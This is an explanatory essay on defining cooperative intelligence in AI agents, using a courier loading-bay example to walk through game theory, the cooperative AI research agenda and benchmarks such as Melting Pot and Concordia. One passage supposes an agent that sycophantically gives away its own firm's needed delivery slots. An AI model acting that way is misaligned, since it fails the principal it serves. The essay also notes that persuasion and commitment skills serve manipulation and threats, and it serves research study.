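# Defining cooperative intelligence and cooperative capabilities in AI

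## What cooperative intelligence is meant to name

Cooperative intelligence is a proposed ability of AI systems, roughly the skill of finding arrangements that leave the parties involved better off and making those arrangements hold. People and organisations can have it too. A group of AI researchers proposed it as a research target in 2020 because they expected that software acting for one person or firm would increasingly have to deal with software acting for another. The field that grew around this idea is called cooperative AI. Its members still disagree about what the ability consists of, and some doubt that it is a single ability.

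### Two firms and a loading bay

Two courier firms, Ash and Birch, deliver to the same shopping street, which has one loading bay with room for one van. Each firm leaves its schedule to an AI agent, a program that takes in information and acts on it without a person approving every step. Both agents send their vans at nine. The vans block each other, and each firm loses twenty minutes a day. Staggering the arrivals would save both firms time. They could do better still by trading slots, because each carries frozen food on some days and printer paper on others.

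If the vans keep colliding, it may be because the agents cannot do any better. Perhaps neither can work out what the other van is carrying. Or perhaps Birch's agent offers to come late today in exchange for the early slot tomorrow, but cannot make that promise believable. Such an agent lacks a *cooperative capability*, which is something an agent can do that helps it and others reach joint gains, whether or not it chooses to do it.

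The agents may also be able to work out the trade and still not make it. A firm might have set up its agent to hold the nine o'clock slot no matter what, or the agent might respond to every past collision by causing another. The problem is then the agent's *cooperative disposition*, or what it tends to do when it could cooperate (some sources call this "propensity"). Saying that a program "wants" to cooperate is shorthand for saying it has such a tendency.

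Each agent also has a *principal*, the firm it works for. Ash's agent could give away every early slot, even those needed for frozen food, because its training rewarded it for pleasing whoever it was talking to. The collisions would stop, but the ice cream would melt. Such an agent is willing to cooperate, but it lacks *individual alignment*, the match between an agent's preferences and those of its own principal.

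"Cooperative skill is distinct from a cooperative disposition," said Allan Dafoe, who led the 2020 group, in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In a negotiation, he would want his AI system to be "a faithful delegate" to its principal's interests rather than nice. In *Cooperative Agents*, part of a course, the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, asks readers to choose between an assistant that always puts the common good first and one that gets them good deals. It expects most people to choose the second. An agent that gives way to everybody is also easy to exploit, so the foundation's call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism.

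Perfectly aligning each agent with its own firm would not clear the bay either, because both firms want nine o'clock and two faithful agents might both insist on it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about AI in general, arguing that aligning agents with different actors does not prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), the paper that set out the research target, describes alignment as a "vertical" problem between an agent and its principal. Cooperative AI in this sense deals mainly with the "horizontal" problem among several principals whose preferences all count, and it takes those preferences as given.

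### Games and payoffs

Researchers usually describe such problems in terms of game theory, the mathematical study of conflict and cooperation. A *game* specifies the players, their options, and each player's payoff for every combination of choices. In the simplest games, each player chooses without knowing the choices of its *co-players*, the other agents in the interaction. In the tables below, Ash's agent picks a row and Birch's agent picks a column. Each cell gives Ash's payoff, then Birch's.

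Suppose first that the bay had two doors, and that each van only needed a door to itself.

| | Birch: left door | Birch: right door |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash: left door** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Ash: right door** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The agents here have purely common interests, because whatever raises one's payoff raises the other's. They can still fail if they cannot communicate, since both may pick the left door. Hammond and colleagues call a failure between agents with the same goal *miscoordination*, and use *conflict* only for failures between agents whose goals differ.

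At the other extreme, suppose one customer on the route needs a courier each morning. Birch charges less, so it gets the job if its van is on the same street as Ash's. Otherwise Ash gets the job.

| | Birch: High Street | Birch: Mill Lane |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash: High Street** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Ash: Mill Lane** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

The firms' interests conflict completely. The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, which makes this a *zero-sum* game, so no agreement could make both firms better off. Chess and Go are also zero-sum.

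The original quarrel over the bay falls between these extremes. Both firms want to avoid a collision, but each wants to be the one that arrives at nine. Game theorists call this a *mixed-motive situation*, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

| | Birch acts on "Ash goes early" | Birch acts on "Birch goes early" |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash acts on "Ash goes early"** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
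| **Ash acts on "Birch goes early"** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Textbooks tell this as a story about two friends who would rather go to a concert together than apart, but disagree about whether to hear Bach or Stravinsky. It introduces the *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Both agents acting on "Ash goes early" is an equilibrium, because either one would lose by switching alone. Both acting on "Birch goes early" is another. The payoffs do not determine which of the two the agents will reach, and the firms prefer different ones.

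The best-known mixed-motive game is harsher. Say that a van, once unloaded, can either leave the bay promptly or linger while the driver sorts parcels for the next street. Lingering helps the van in the bay and costs the van behind it rather more. With the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use:

| | Birch leaves promptly | Birch lingers |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash leaves promptly** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
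| **Ash lingers** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If Birch leaves promptly, Ash gets 1.5 by lingering and 1 by leaving. If Birch lingers, Ash gets 0 by lingering and −0.5 by leaving. Ash therefore does better by lingering whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. Both linger and get 0, although both could have had 1 by leaving promptly. This is the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, named after a story about two arrested robbers. Each can go free by confessing while the other stays silent, but if both confess, both fare worse than if neither had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a game has this structure when each player's payoff is highest for defecting alone, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone, in that order. Mutual defection is then the only Nash equilibrium. The entry adds that a simple exchange of goods fits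 the pattern if each side must decide whether to hand over its part without being sure the other will.

A *joint gain*, which economists call a Pareto improvement, is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from the cell where both linger to the cell where both leave promptly would be a joint gain. A *social welfare function* turns everyone's payoffs into one number, most simply by adding them up. A change can raise this sum without being a joint gain. If both vans linger and then Birch alone becomes prompt, the sum rises from 0 to 1, but Birch is half a point worse off. If the welfare function were instead the lowest payoff, the same change would reduce welfare. Definitions of cooperative intelligence sometimes use joint gains and sometimes social welfare, and the choice affects which agents count as cooperative.

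The agents can escape the dilemma if their vans keep meeting. Suppose that each agent leaves promptly until the other lingers, and from then on always lingers itself. The mathematician John Nash described this rule in his comments on the first Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and he noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end. Let *p* be the chance, after each day, that the vans will meet again the next day. An agent that stays prompt can expect a total of 1 + *p* + *p*² + …, or 1/(1 − *p*), while an agent that lingers gets 1.5 once and nothing afterwards. Staying prompt is therefore at least as good as lingering when *p* is at least one third. The rule requires each agent to have the capabilities to remember what the other did yesterday and predict how it will respond tomorrow, but it doesn't require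 either agent to become kinder. A binding promise to leave promptly if and only if the other van does so would solve the problem even for vans that meet once, provided that an agent can make such a promise credible.

### Where the research target came from

Dafoe and colleagues criticized their own field, machine learning, for concentrating on two-player zero-sum games, which give a program no opportunity to cooperate. Seven of the eight authors worked at DeepMind, the AI laboratory known for programs that play Go and StarCraft. Their criticism was aimed especially at reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it.

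To check the charge, they sorted papers on multi-agent problems by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", and counted which kinds of situation different fields cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10–15 per cent of multi-agent citations were to work on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2 per cent in economics and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research. Sorting by keyword is crude, as they acknowledge, and even by this count most of machine learning's citations went elsewhere, but the contrast between fields is still large. They also report that there are 144 games with two players and two options each, when classified by how the players rank the outcomes, and that the great majority contain some common interest, which makes the contrast look odder.

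AI researchers had a good reason to focus on two-player zero-sum games. A computer can find the equilibrium efficiently, and playing it guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does. Mixed-motive games offer no such guarantee, and they involve trust and bargaining. Dafoe and colleagues wanted AI research to move towards these games and to study how agents understand one another, communicate, make commitments and build institutions. They concluded that cooperative intelligence is among "the kinds of intelligence humanity most needs". The next year, in *Cooperative AI*, published in *Nature*, Dafoe and colleagues (2021) called on scientists to reconceive AI as "deeply social".

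The 2020 paper led to the creation of the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a summary from GovAI, the research centre of which Dafoe is president. The foundation's mission is to support research that improves the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI. On its website, the foundation defines cooperative intelligence as the skills required for promoting cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, and adds that "further research is required to fully conceptualise and define these skills".

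That definition specifies the purpose of the skills but not their content. It covers both a negotiator's understanding of what the other side wants and the ability to make promises others can rely on, but leaves open whether an agent with one is likely to have the other. This matters for funding because the foundation wants to speed up skills that raise social welfare relative to *dual-use* ones, which serve deception or threats as well as cooperation, and it has to be able to tell them apart.

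Much of the newer work studies *language-model agents*, which combine a model that produces text with ordinary program code that feeds it observations, stores its memory and helps turn its text into actions. These agents can bargain in plain English over situations that nobody has written down as a payoff table, so researchers can now use a far wider range of tests to study what cooperative intelligence is.

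### Four views

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, treat cooperative intelligence as a single measurable ability to achieve mutual gains across many environments and with many co-players. Cecilia Tilli, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, would instead break cooperative behaviour into capabilities and dispositions and study each separately. Some expect cooperation to come with *general capability*, a system's performance across tasks of all kinds. Dafoe, who has doubts, calls the extreme form of this view the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Others argue that a system's goals matter more than its capabilities, since developers could simply build friendly agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's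 *Mixed Motive Settings* answers this objection by pointing to the financial incentives to build agents that are strategic and hard to exploit.

Some of the disagreement is about what should count as success when measuring cooperative skill, and whether an agent that is good at sharing a loading bay will also be good at negotiating a contract or protecting a fishery. Some is about whether anyone can test this skill separately from willingness to cooperate and loyalty to a principal. The rest is about what developers should do. They have less reason to fund cooperative skill separately if it improves on its own as systems become more capable, and they may have reason not to fund it if it can't improve without also improving skill at threats and deception.

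## The view that cooperative intelligence is one measurable ability

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers can measure cooperative intelligence with a single score that predicts how well an agent will find and secure joint gains in new situations and with new partners. They reason that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments, then cooperative intelligence is the ability to achieve joint gains in many environments and with many co-players. Such a score would help a courier firm that buys an agent to run its vans this year but may want it to bargain with suppliers next year, or to share a warehouse with a rival that does not exist yet. The firm cannot test the agent on those dealings in advance.

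### Intelligence as a weighted sum

The first half of that argument comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they went through definitions by psychologists and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

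The agent, π, is a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a maze, a game of chess or a morning at the loading bay. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. The set E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within that cap. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with each extra bit, so an environment of 10 bits counts about a thousand times as much as one of 20 bits. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all the environments in E.

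The formula gives higher scores to agents that can do many different things. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, would get a very low Υ because it could do nothing else. A crude program that records how well each action has worked, and usually repeats the one that worked best, would score higher.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter presented Υ as a definition and left practical tests for later. They also justify its weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this use of the razor. The objection is stronger when the environment contains other agents, because the simplest partners do the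 same thing every time, and it is hard to see why dealing with them should count most.

### Taking the co-players out of the environment

In Legg and Hutter's formula, Birch's agent is part of the environment that Ash's agent faces, like the width of the bay. An agent's Υ therefore does not depend on how other agents perform. Legg and Hutter counted this as an advantage because it puts all agents on one scale.

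The drawback is that hardly any of these environments contain anybody worth cooperating with. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, point out that picking environments at random will practically never produce social behaviour. They therefore separate the co-players from the environment. Leaving out a further average over the roles an agent might play, their formula is:

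Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) × [ Σ w(ℓ) × R(π, μ, ℓ) ]

The outer sum runs over environments, and the inner sum runs over line-ups ℓ of co-players. R is the agent's average reward in that environment with that line-up. The test designer now chooses the weights w, and the score depends on them. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo conclude that social intelligence is a relative property, which has no definite value until somebody specifies the other agents.

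The loading bay shows how much this matters. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma over lingering in the bay, and let the vans meet on ten mornings. A *guarded* agent follows the rule that Nash described, and stops being prompt for good once the other van lingers. A *lingering* agent always lingers. With the payoffs given earlier, their average reward per morning is:

| Co-player | Guarded agent | Lingering agent |
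|---|---|---|
| Always leaves promptly | 1 | 1.5 |
| Guarded | 1 | 0.15 |
| Always lingers | −0.05 | 0 |

The guarded agent does far better than the lingering agent when their co-players are guarded. The lingering agent does better among pushovers and slightly better among other lingering agents. If the co-players are a mixture of guarded agents and pushovers, the lingering agent does better once pushovers make up more than about 63 per cent of them. A test designer could therefore reverse the ranking by choosing different co-players, without changing either agent.

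Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define *competitive* social intelligence as the ability to perform best where other agents compete for the same rewards, and *cooperative* social intelligence as the ability to perform best where other agents share the same rewards. They formalise sharing as teams whose members all receive the same reward at every step. This fits the bay with two doors, where the firms' interests coincide, but not the quarrel over the nine o'clock slot, where both firms gain from a deal but one gains more. They note that the two abilities can mix, for example when players in a purely competitive game form an alliance. Because their definitions concern only performance, an agent that is generous and outgoing but gets little reward is sociable in their terms, but not socially intelligent.

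They also warn that putting several agents into a test does not make it a social test. For example, two agents could each solve a separate maze and receive the average of their two scores as a reward. Their rewards would be identical, but neither agent could affect what the other does. They propose swapping the co-players to see whether the tested agent then acts differently and receives a different reward.

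### From Melting Pot to Concordia

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) introduced Melting Pot, the first large test suite built on this separation, for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The *substrate* is the physical part of a game (its map, objects and rules). In one substrate, players earn reward by picking berries, but the berries stop growing unless somebody takes time away from picking to clean the river. Adding a *background population* of ready-made co-players turns a substrate into a *scenario*. Developers can train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like but never see the background population. The score is the average reward of the agents under test, called the *focal* agents.

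Leibo and colleagues explain the design with self-driving cars. A manufacturer doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so it has to test for both. The suite began with more than 80 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the principle that a measure of social skill must use unfamiliar situations, since an agent that has only learned to work with its training partners is likely to fail with others. One early result was that agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward, a direct way to train cooperation, often coped worse with new situations than agents trained to maximise their own reward.

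Melting Pot includes purely competitive games, so its overall score covers more than cooperation. Smith and colleagues narrowed the idea and applied it to agents that use language. Their protocol runs in Concordia, a simulator in which agents read descriptions of their surroundings and write the actions they attempt. A language model called the Game Master then determines what happens.

To test an agent, the designers first choose a substrate, such as one in which friends pick a pub for the evening. The friends would all rather drink together, but they prefer different pubs, and a pub may close without warning. The designers then write background players with recognisably human habits, such as naive altruism, stubbornness, or cooperating only with those who cooperate. In a *resident* scenario, copies of the focal agent are the majority and the background players a minority. If the minority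 is uncooperative, the scenario tests whether the copies keep cooperating with each other. In a *visitor* scenario, the focal agent is in the minority and has to notice how the others do things and fit in.

The scenario must also be "cooperation-eliciting", meaning that the focal agent can do well for itself if and only if it takes the opportunities for joint gains. In the table above, the scenario with a guarded co-player meets this condition, but the one with a pushover does not, because the focal agent does best by lingering.

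Finally, the designers score the scenario by the proportion of agents in the population that play cooperative strategies together. They decide beforehand which strategies count as cooperative. If three of the four friends play them together, the score is 0.75. With this score, the designers do not have to judge whether Ann's enjoyment of her favourite pub outweighs Bob's disappointment, a kind of comparison that economists have long found difficult.

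### The 2024 contest

Smith and colleagues tested the protocol in a 2024 contest at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, which all had to run on the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code around it. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked the agents on unseen ones. Besides the pubs, the substrates involved haggling over fruit, organising a strike, forming an alliance between two villages, and taking part in a reality show built from short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

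The contest scored each agent by its individual reward rather than by the proportion of cooperators, on the grounds that agents would have to cooperate skilfully to earn a high reward. On a scale from the lowest possible reward to the highest, the average agent scored 0.426. Only five agents did clearly better than the organisers' baseline, the "rational agent".

Before the contest, the organisers tagged each scenario with the abilities they thought it would require. The average agent's expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of these abilities a scenario required: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. Because the tags came first, this is decent evidence that the scenarios tested the intended abilities. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, which serves manipulation as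 well as cooperation. The worst agents were notably bad at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

We can learn little about today's systems from these numbers. Gemma 2 sometimes produced text irrelevant to the situation, and contestants complained that their agents would say one thing and do another. Several found that their agents did much better on the practice scenarios, so the agents may have overfitted to them. In a survey of the teams, those who rated their programming skill higher tended to finish higher (a correlation of −0.81, where rank 1 is best), while knowledge of game theory made little difference. The contest probably measured, in part, the ability to write good code around a weak model.

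Researchers have since tested newer models with other measures. *COOP²* (2026) runs teams of three or six agents, using GPT-5.4 among other models, and records whether they complete the task, what messages they send, and how well they respect the constraints on their joint work. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 downloadable models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, play six games from behavioural economics. They then tested the same models in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget.

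### Do the scores move together?

If cooperative intelligence is one ability, agents that do well in one cooperative situation should tend to do well in others. When scores on different scenarios rise and fall together, almost any way of weighting the scenarios produces the same ranking of agents. Otherwise, the designer's choice of weights may determine which agent ranks first.

Language models that score well on one test of general capability tend to score well on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study by Ilić and Gignac in which scores on different tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and a single underlying factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation.

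The evidence about cooperation is less direct. In the Concordia contest, an agent called Megamind came first or second in the main phase under all five ranking rules, which suggests a real and fairly general advantage. But in the final round, where the five leading entries and the baseline played one another, Megamind came last of the six on Elo, the rating system used in chess, and fourth under three other rules. The entry that had been fourth on Elo in the main phase won the final under every rule. The ranking therefore depended on the partners, as Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo would have predicted. The contest was also a poor test for a general factor, because all the agents shared one language model and many scored about the same.

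A harder test comes from an earlier contest, which used Melting Pot. The organisers had marked which of 16 demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness, were present in each of its 51 unseen scenarios. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) kept the seven demands that were distinct and that made scenarios harder. For each entry, they estimated a base chance, ρ, of doing well when a demand is absent, and an ability, θ, for each demand when it is present. Their model multiplies the seven resulting numbers, so strength in reciprocity cannot make up for weakness in forgiveness.

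The contest was meant to find the most cooperatively intelligent agent, but it apparently rewarded something else. The high scorers had high base chances, meaning that they did best where the scenario made no cooperative demands. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The winning team had hand-written its agent's behaviour to suit the particular substrates.

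This counts against the Melting Pot score as a measure of cooperative intelligence, but less clearly against the existence of a single ability. Tešić and colleagues assumed seven separate abilities from the start, and compared their model with general-purpose prediction methods rather than with a model with only one ability. Some demands appeared in very few scenarios, so the estimates for them are imprecise.

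Results also differed widely between the games that Kumar and colleagues used. In one, ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10 and earn twice the lowest effort in the group minus their own. Play was close to the best joint outcome 64 per cent of the time. In another, ten players can each take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100, and whatever is left is tripled and shared equally. If everybody takes the maximum they get 10 each, and if nobody takes anything they get 30 each, but a player always gains by taking one more. Play was close to the best joint outcome 0.5 per cent of the time. This gap doesn't refute the single-ability view, because players could still rank in the same order on both games even if one is much harder.

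A bigger problem for the view is that the games did not relate to teamwork in a consistent way. Models that chose high effort in the first game wrote more accurate but less complete reports, while models that gave more to their group in a third game wrote reports that were both less accurate and less complete. A single general ability should help on every measure. However, the pattern could be partly a statistical artefact, because each estimate holds the other games constant, and such estimates can change sign when results in the games are correlated. The sample is also small, since the thousands of runs come from only 41 models.

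The same study offers some support for the view. A cooperative ability worth measuring should be distinct from general capability, and performance in the games still helped predict the teams' results after Kumar and colleagues controlled for model size and scores on three standard benchmarks. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) also found almost no relation between models' general ratings and their performance on a collaborative task, although it tested only eight models.

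Related research on social intelligence, a broader idea that includes empathy and cultural knowledge, finds that abilities partly overlap. In *PerSo* (2026), a test built around persuasion, models that were better at understanding a social situation were usually also better at acting in it. But the two skills improved at different rates as models grew, and the ranking of models sometimes reversed between them. *NICE* (2026) divides social intelligence into 11 dimensions because an overall score doesn't show where a model falls short.

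Even if cooperative intelligence is not one ability, it could still be one measurable quantity. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, and leave open what those capacities are. Similarly, a decathlon score is useful even though throwing a javelin and running 1,500 metres suit different physiques. But the decathlon has an agreed points table, and nobody has agreed how much haggling should count relative to organising a strike. Such a score also wouldn't give the courier firm the prediction it wanted about dealings that are not on the test.

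### Skill or willingness?

An agent may also score well because it is inclined to cooperate, rather than because it is good at it. Kumar and colleagues score models in the token game by how little they take, so a program that prints "0" every round gets a perfect score. They therefore describe their finding as a cooperative *disposition*. A small change in what an agent is told can also alter its choices. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that telling language models how similar their co-player is to them can induce them to cooperate, and it would be odd to say that the message made them more skilful.

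Smith and colleagues reply that in a cooperation-eliciting scenario, an agent gets a good result for itself only if it finds the joint gains, so a program with a fixed habit of being nice should not get far. It would still have to work out which pub is open and persuade its friends to go there. The organisers also included some co-players who offered no chance to cooperate, and told contestants to avoid needless losses. Nobody knew the test scenarios beforehand, so hand-written behaviour of the kind that won the Melting Pot contest would have been much harder to use.

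The reply works better for the contest's score, which was individual reward, than for the protocol's count of cooperators. An agent that gives everything away earns little individual reward, but a count of cooperators might give it the highest score. However, an agent can also increase its individual reward by exploiting others. The protocol includes naive altruists among its types of background player, and Smith and colleagues write that the test scenarios contained "multiple opportunities for exploitation of irrational behavior". They report that defecting *typically* lowered an agent's reward, and that agents which a language model rated as fairer and more empathetic tended to earn more. Both findings support them, but "typically" is weaker than the "only if" in their definition.

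Low scores would be hard to interpret even in a perfectly designed scenario. An agent that finds joint gains with many strangers must be both able and inclined to do so. An agent that fails may have missed a mutually beneficial deal, or may have seen it and held out for a better one, and would get the same score either way.

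## The view that it is a set of separate capabilities

Developers also can't tell from a low score what to fix. Birch's agent may have misjudged what the other side wanted, worded a good offer badly, or made a promise that nobody believed, and each of these faults needs a different fix. Some researchers would therefore study the parts of cooperative ability separately instead of treating it as a single ability. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for research proposals, invites work on identifying and measuring such capabilities, and on whether AI systems should have them.

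Dafoe and colleagues named four capabilities. *Understanding* means taking into account what other agents believe, want and are likely to do. *Communication* means exchanging information with them, even when they have reasons to deceive. *Commitment* is the ability to make credible promises or threats. *Institutions* are shared rules, from informal customs to legal systems. The list was mainly a way to organise research, and they also wrote of humanity's "general cooperative intelligence", so they were not rejecting the idea of a single ability. A stronger reading is that cooperative intelligence consists only of these four capabilities. One way to test that reading is to remove each one in turn and see whether cooperation fails.

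### Taking the parts away

In the first game, one agent lacks only understanding. Each firm has loaded some of the other's parcels by mistake, and the agents must choose where to meet and swap them. The payoffs in this game and the next two come from Dafoe and colleagues.

| | Birch: High Street | Birch: Mill Lane |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash: High Street** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Ash: Mill Lane** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

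Ash is content with either street as long as Birch is there. Birch has other customers on the High Street and gains nothing from Mill Lane, so it will go to the High Street whatever Ash does. If Ash knew this, it would go there too, and both would get 1. But if Ash thinks there is more than about a 48 per cent chance that Birch will be in Mill Lane, it will go there and get 0, while Birch gets 0.5. Announcing "Mill Lane" and sticking to it would not help, because Birch would still go to the High Street. Birch could explain what it wants, but Ash lacks the skill to turn that explanation into a prediction of where Birch's van will go.

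In the next game, both agents know the whole table and still cannot tell what to do. A furniture shop offers a job that needs two vans.

| | Birch: joint job | Birch: usual round |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash: joint job** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Ash: usual round** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

This is the *Stag Hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Both taking the job is an equilibrium, and so is both staying on their rounds. Ash should turn up only if it thinks Birch is more than about 55 per cent likely to, and Birch has to make the same guess about Ash. One message from Ash, "I'll be there", is enough to coordinate them. Birch can believe it, because an agent that meant to stay on its round would get 0 wherever the other van went, so it would gain nothing by lying. If Ash can't send the message, binding itself to turn up doesn't help, because Birch won't know.

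Talk works less well when interests conflict. Suppose that two vans meet head-on in an alley, a game known as *Chicken*.

| | Birch reverses | Birch drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash reverses** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Ash drives on** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Ash can announce that it is driving on, but Birch can pretend not to hear, and if neither gives way both get 0. If Ash could visibly bind itself to driving on, Birch would do better to reverse (the same ability makes threats work). A sign giving priority to one direction would also settle the alley, but it would not settle the Prisoner's Dilemma over lingering in the bay. Both agents can understand the payoffs, talk at length and read a notice asking vans to leave promptly, but each still gains half a point by lingering, so they need a binding promise.

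Dafoe and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma again to illustrate institutions. This is a problem for their method, because a binding promise to match the other van already solves the game and leaves institutions nothing to add. Institutions are needed only if Ash can keep a promise but cannot prove that it will. Suppose Ash meets a different van every morning and nobody keeps records. Ash leaves promptly, as it promised, the stranger lingers, and Ash gets −0.5. A public record of past conduct would give the stranger a reason to leave promptly and a reason to believe Ash, but no agent can create such a record alone.

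Norms count as institutions too. One example in the paper is tit-for-tat, in which each van copies what the other did last time. But with these payoffs, a van whose tit-for-tat partner has just lingered does better to forgive than to retaliate if the chance of meeting again is above one third. In that case, self-interest alone would not keep the vans enforcing the norm.

### Where the agent ends

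The fourth item, institutions, fits poorly with the other three because of a distinction that Dafoe and colleagues draw themselves. From the *individual perspective*, a researcher asks how one agent can achieve its goals among others, and usually works on that agent's skills. From the *planner perspective*, a researcher asks how a whole population could do better, and usually works on its rules. Retraining Ash's agent belongs to the individual perspective, and hiring a warden for the loading bay belongs to the planner perspective. Dafoe and colleagues place understanding, communication and commitment under the individual perspective and institutions under the planner perspective, so their list mixes an agent's skills with features of its surroundings.

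Those surroundings can matter a great deal. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six language models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, play four games in which individual gain conflicts with collective welfare. They told each model to maximise its own points and then varied the rules. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everybody defects and 1 the payoff if everybody cooperates, the average results were:

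| Rules added to the game | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Changing partners, with records of past play | 0.23–0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 0.70 |
| Binding contracts with payments | 0.80 |

The models were the same throughout, so the difference came from the rules. It would be odd to say that Ash's agent became more intelligent when the street got a contract system, especially since Birch's agent could use it too.

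But the models did part of the institution-building themselves. In the games with mediators or contracts, every player proposed one and the players then voted. Some models also used the rules much better than others. With a mediator available, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on averaged 0.87 and GPT-4o only 0.24. These differences suggest replacing "institutions" on the list with skill at working with institutions. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) describes such a skill, an "organizational competence" to represent organisations and take part in them. According to *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), an agent also needs to know its "institutional neighborhood", meaning who has authority over it, whom it has authority over, and which norms apply. But knowing who is in charge looks like a kind of understanding, and proposing a contract looks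 like a kind of communication, so the fourth item on the list may not be separate from the others.

One could instead accept that some intelligence belongs to groups. Dafoe and colleagues define *social intelligence* as the ability of groups to cooperate effectively, and *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) describes the intelligence involved in finding solutions as split between the agents and the mechanism that links them. On this account, a street can be cooperatively intelligent, but that intelligence is not a property of Ash's agent.

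The boundary is also hard to draw for commitment. An agent can bind itself crudely on its own by doing something hard to reverse, but a promise that depends on what the other side does usually needs outside help. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes connecting agents to commitment devices such as legal contracts and escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have delivered. Even communication requires a shared vocabulary, which no agent can have by itself. The first three items are therefore mostly, but not entirely, skills of an agent, while institutions are mostly not.

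### Necessary, sufficient, measurable

None of the four parts is necessary in every situation. Agents whose interests coincide need no binding promises, and Dafoe and colleagues note that better information and stronger commitment can substitute for each other. Extra understanding can even do harm. If two vans know that they will meet on exactly ten mornings, both will linger on the tenth, because there is no future cooperation left to protect. Cooperating on the ninth then protects nothing either, so both will linger that morning too, and so on back to the first. Vans that are less sure what the other knows may keep cooperating. The strongest defensible claim is that, for each part, agents without it fail in some situations.

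Whether these capabilities are together enough for cooperation depends on how rational the agents are. Dafoe and colleagues cite an argument from political science that rational parties fail to cooperate only if they lack information or cannot commit. Disputes over a prize that nobody can divide are a commitment problem, because the parties could toss a coin for it if they could bind themselves to accept the result. If this is right, understanding, communication and commitment are enough for rational agents to cooperate, and institutions matter as a means to those three.

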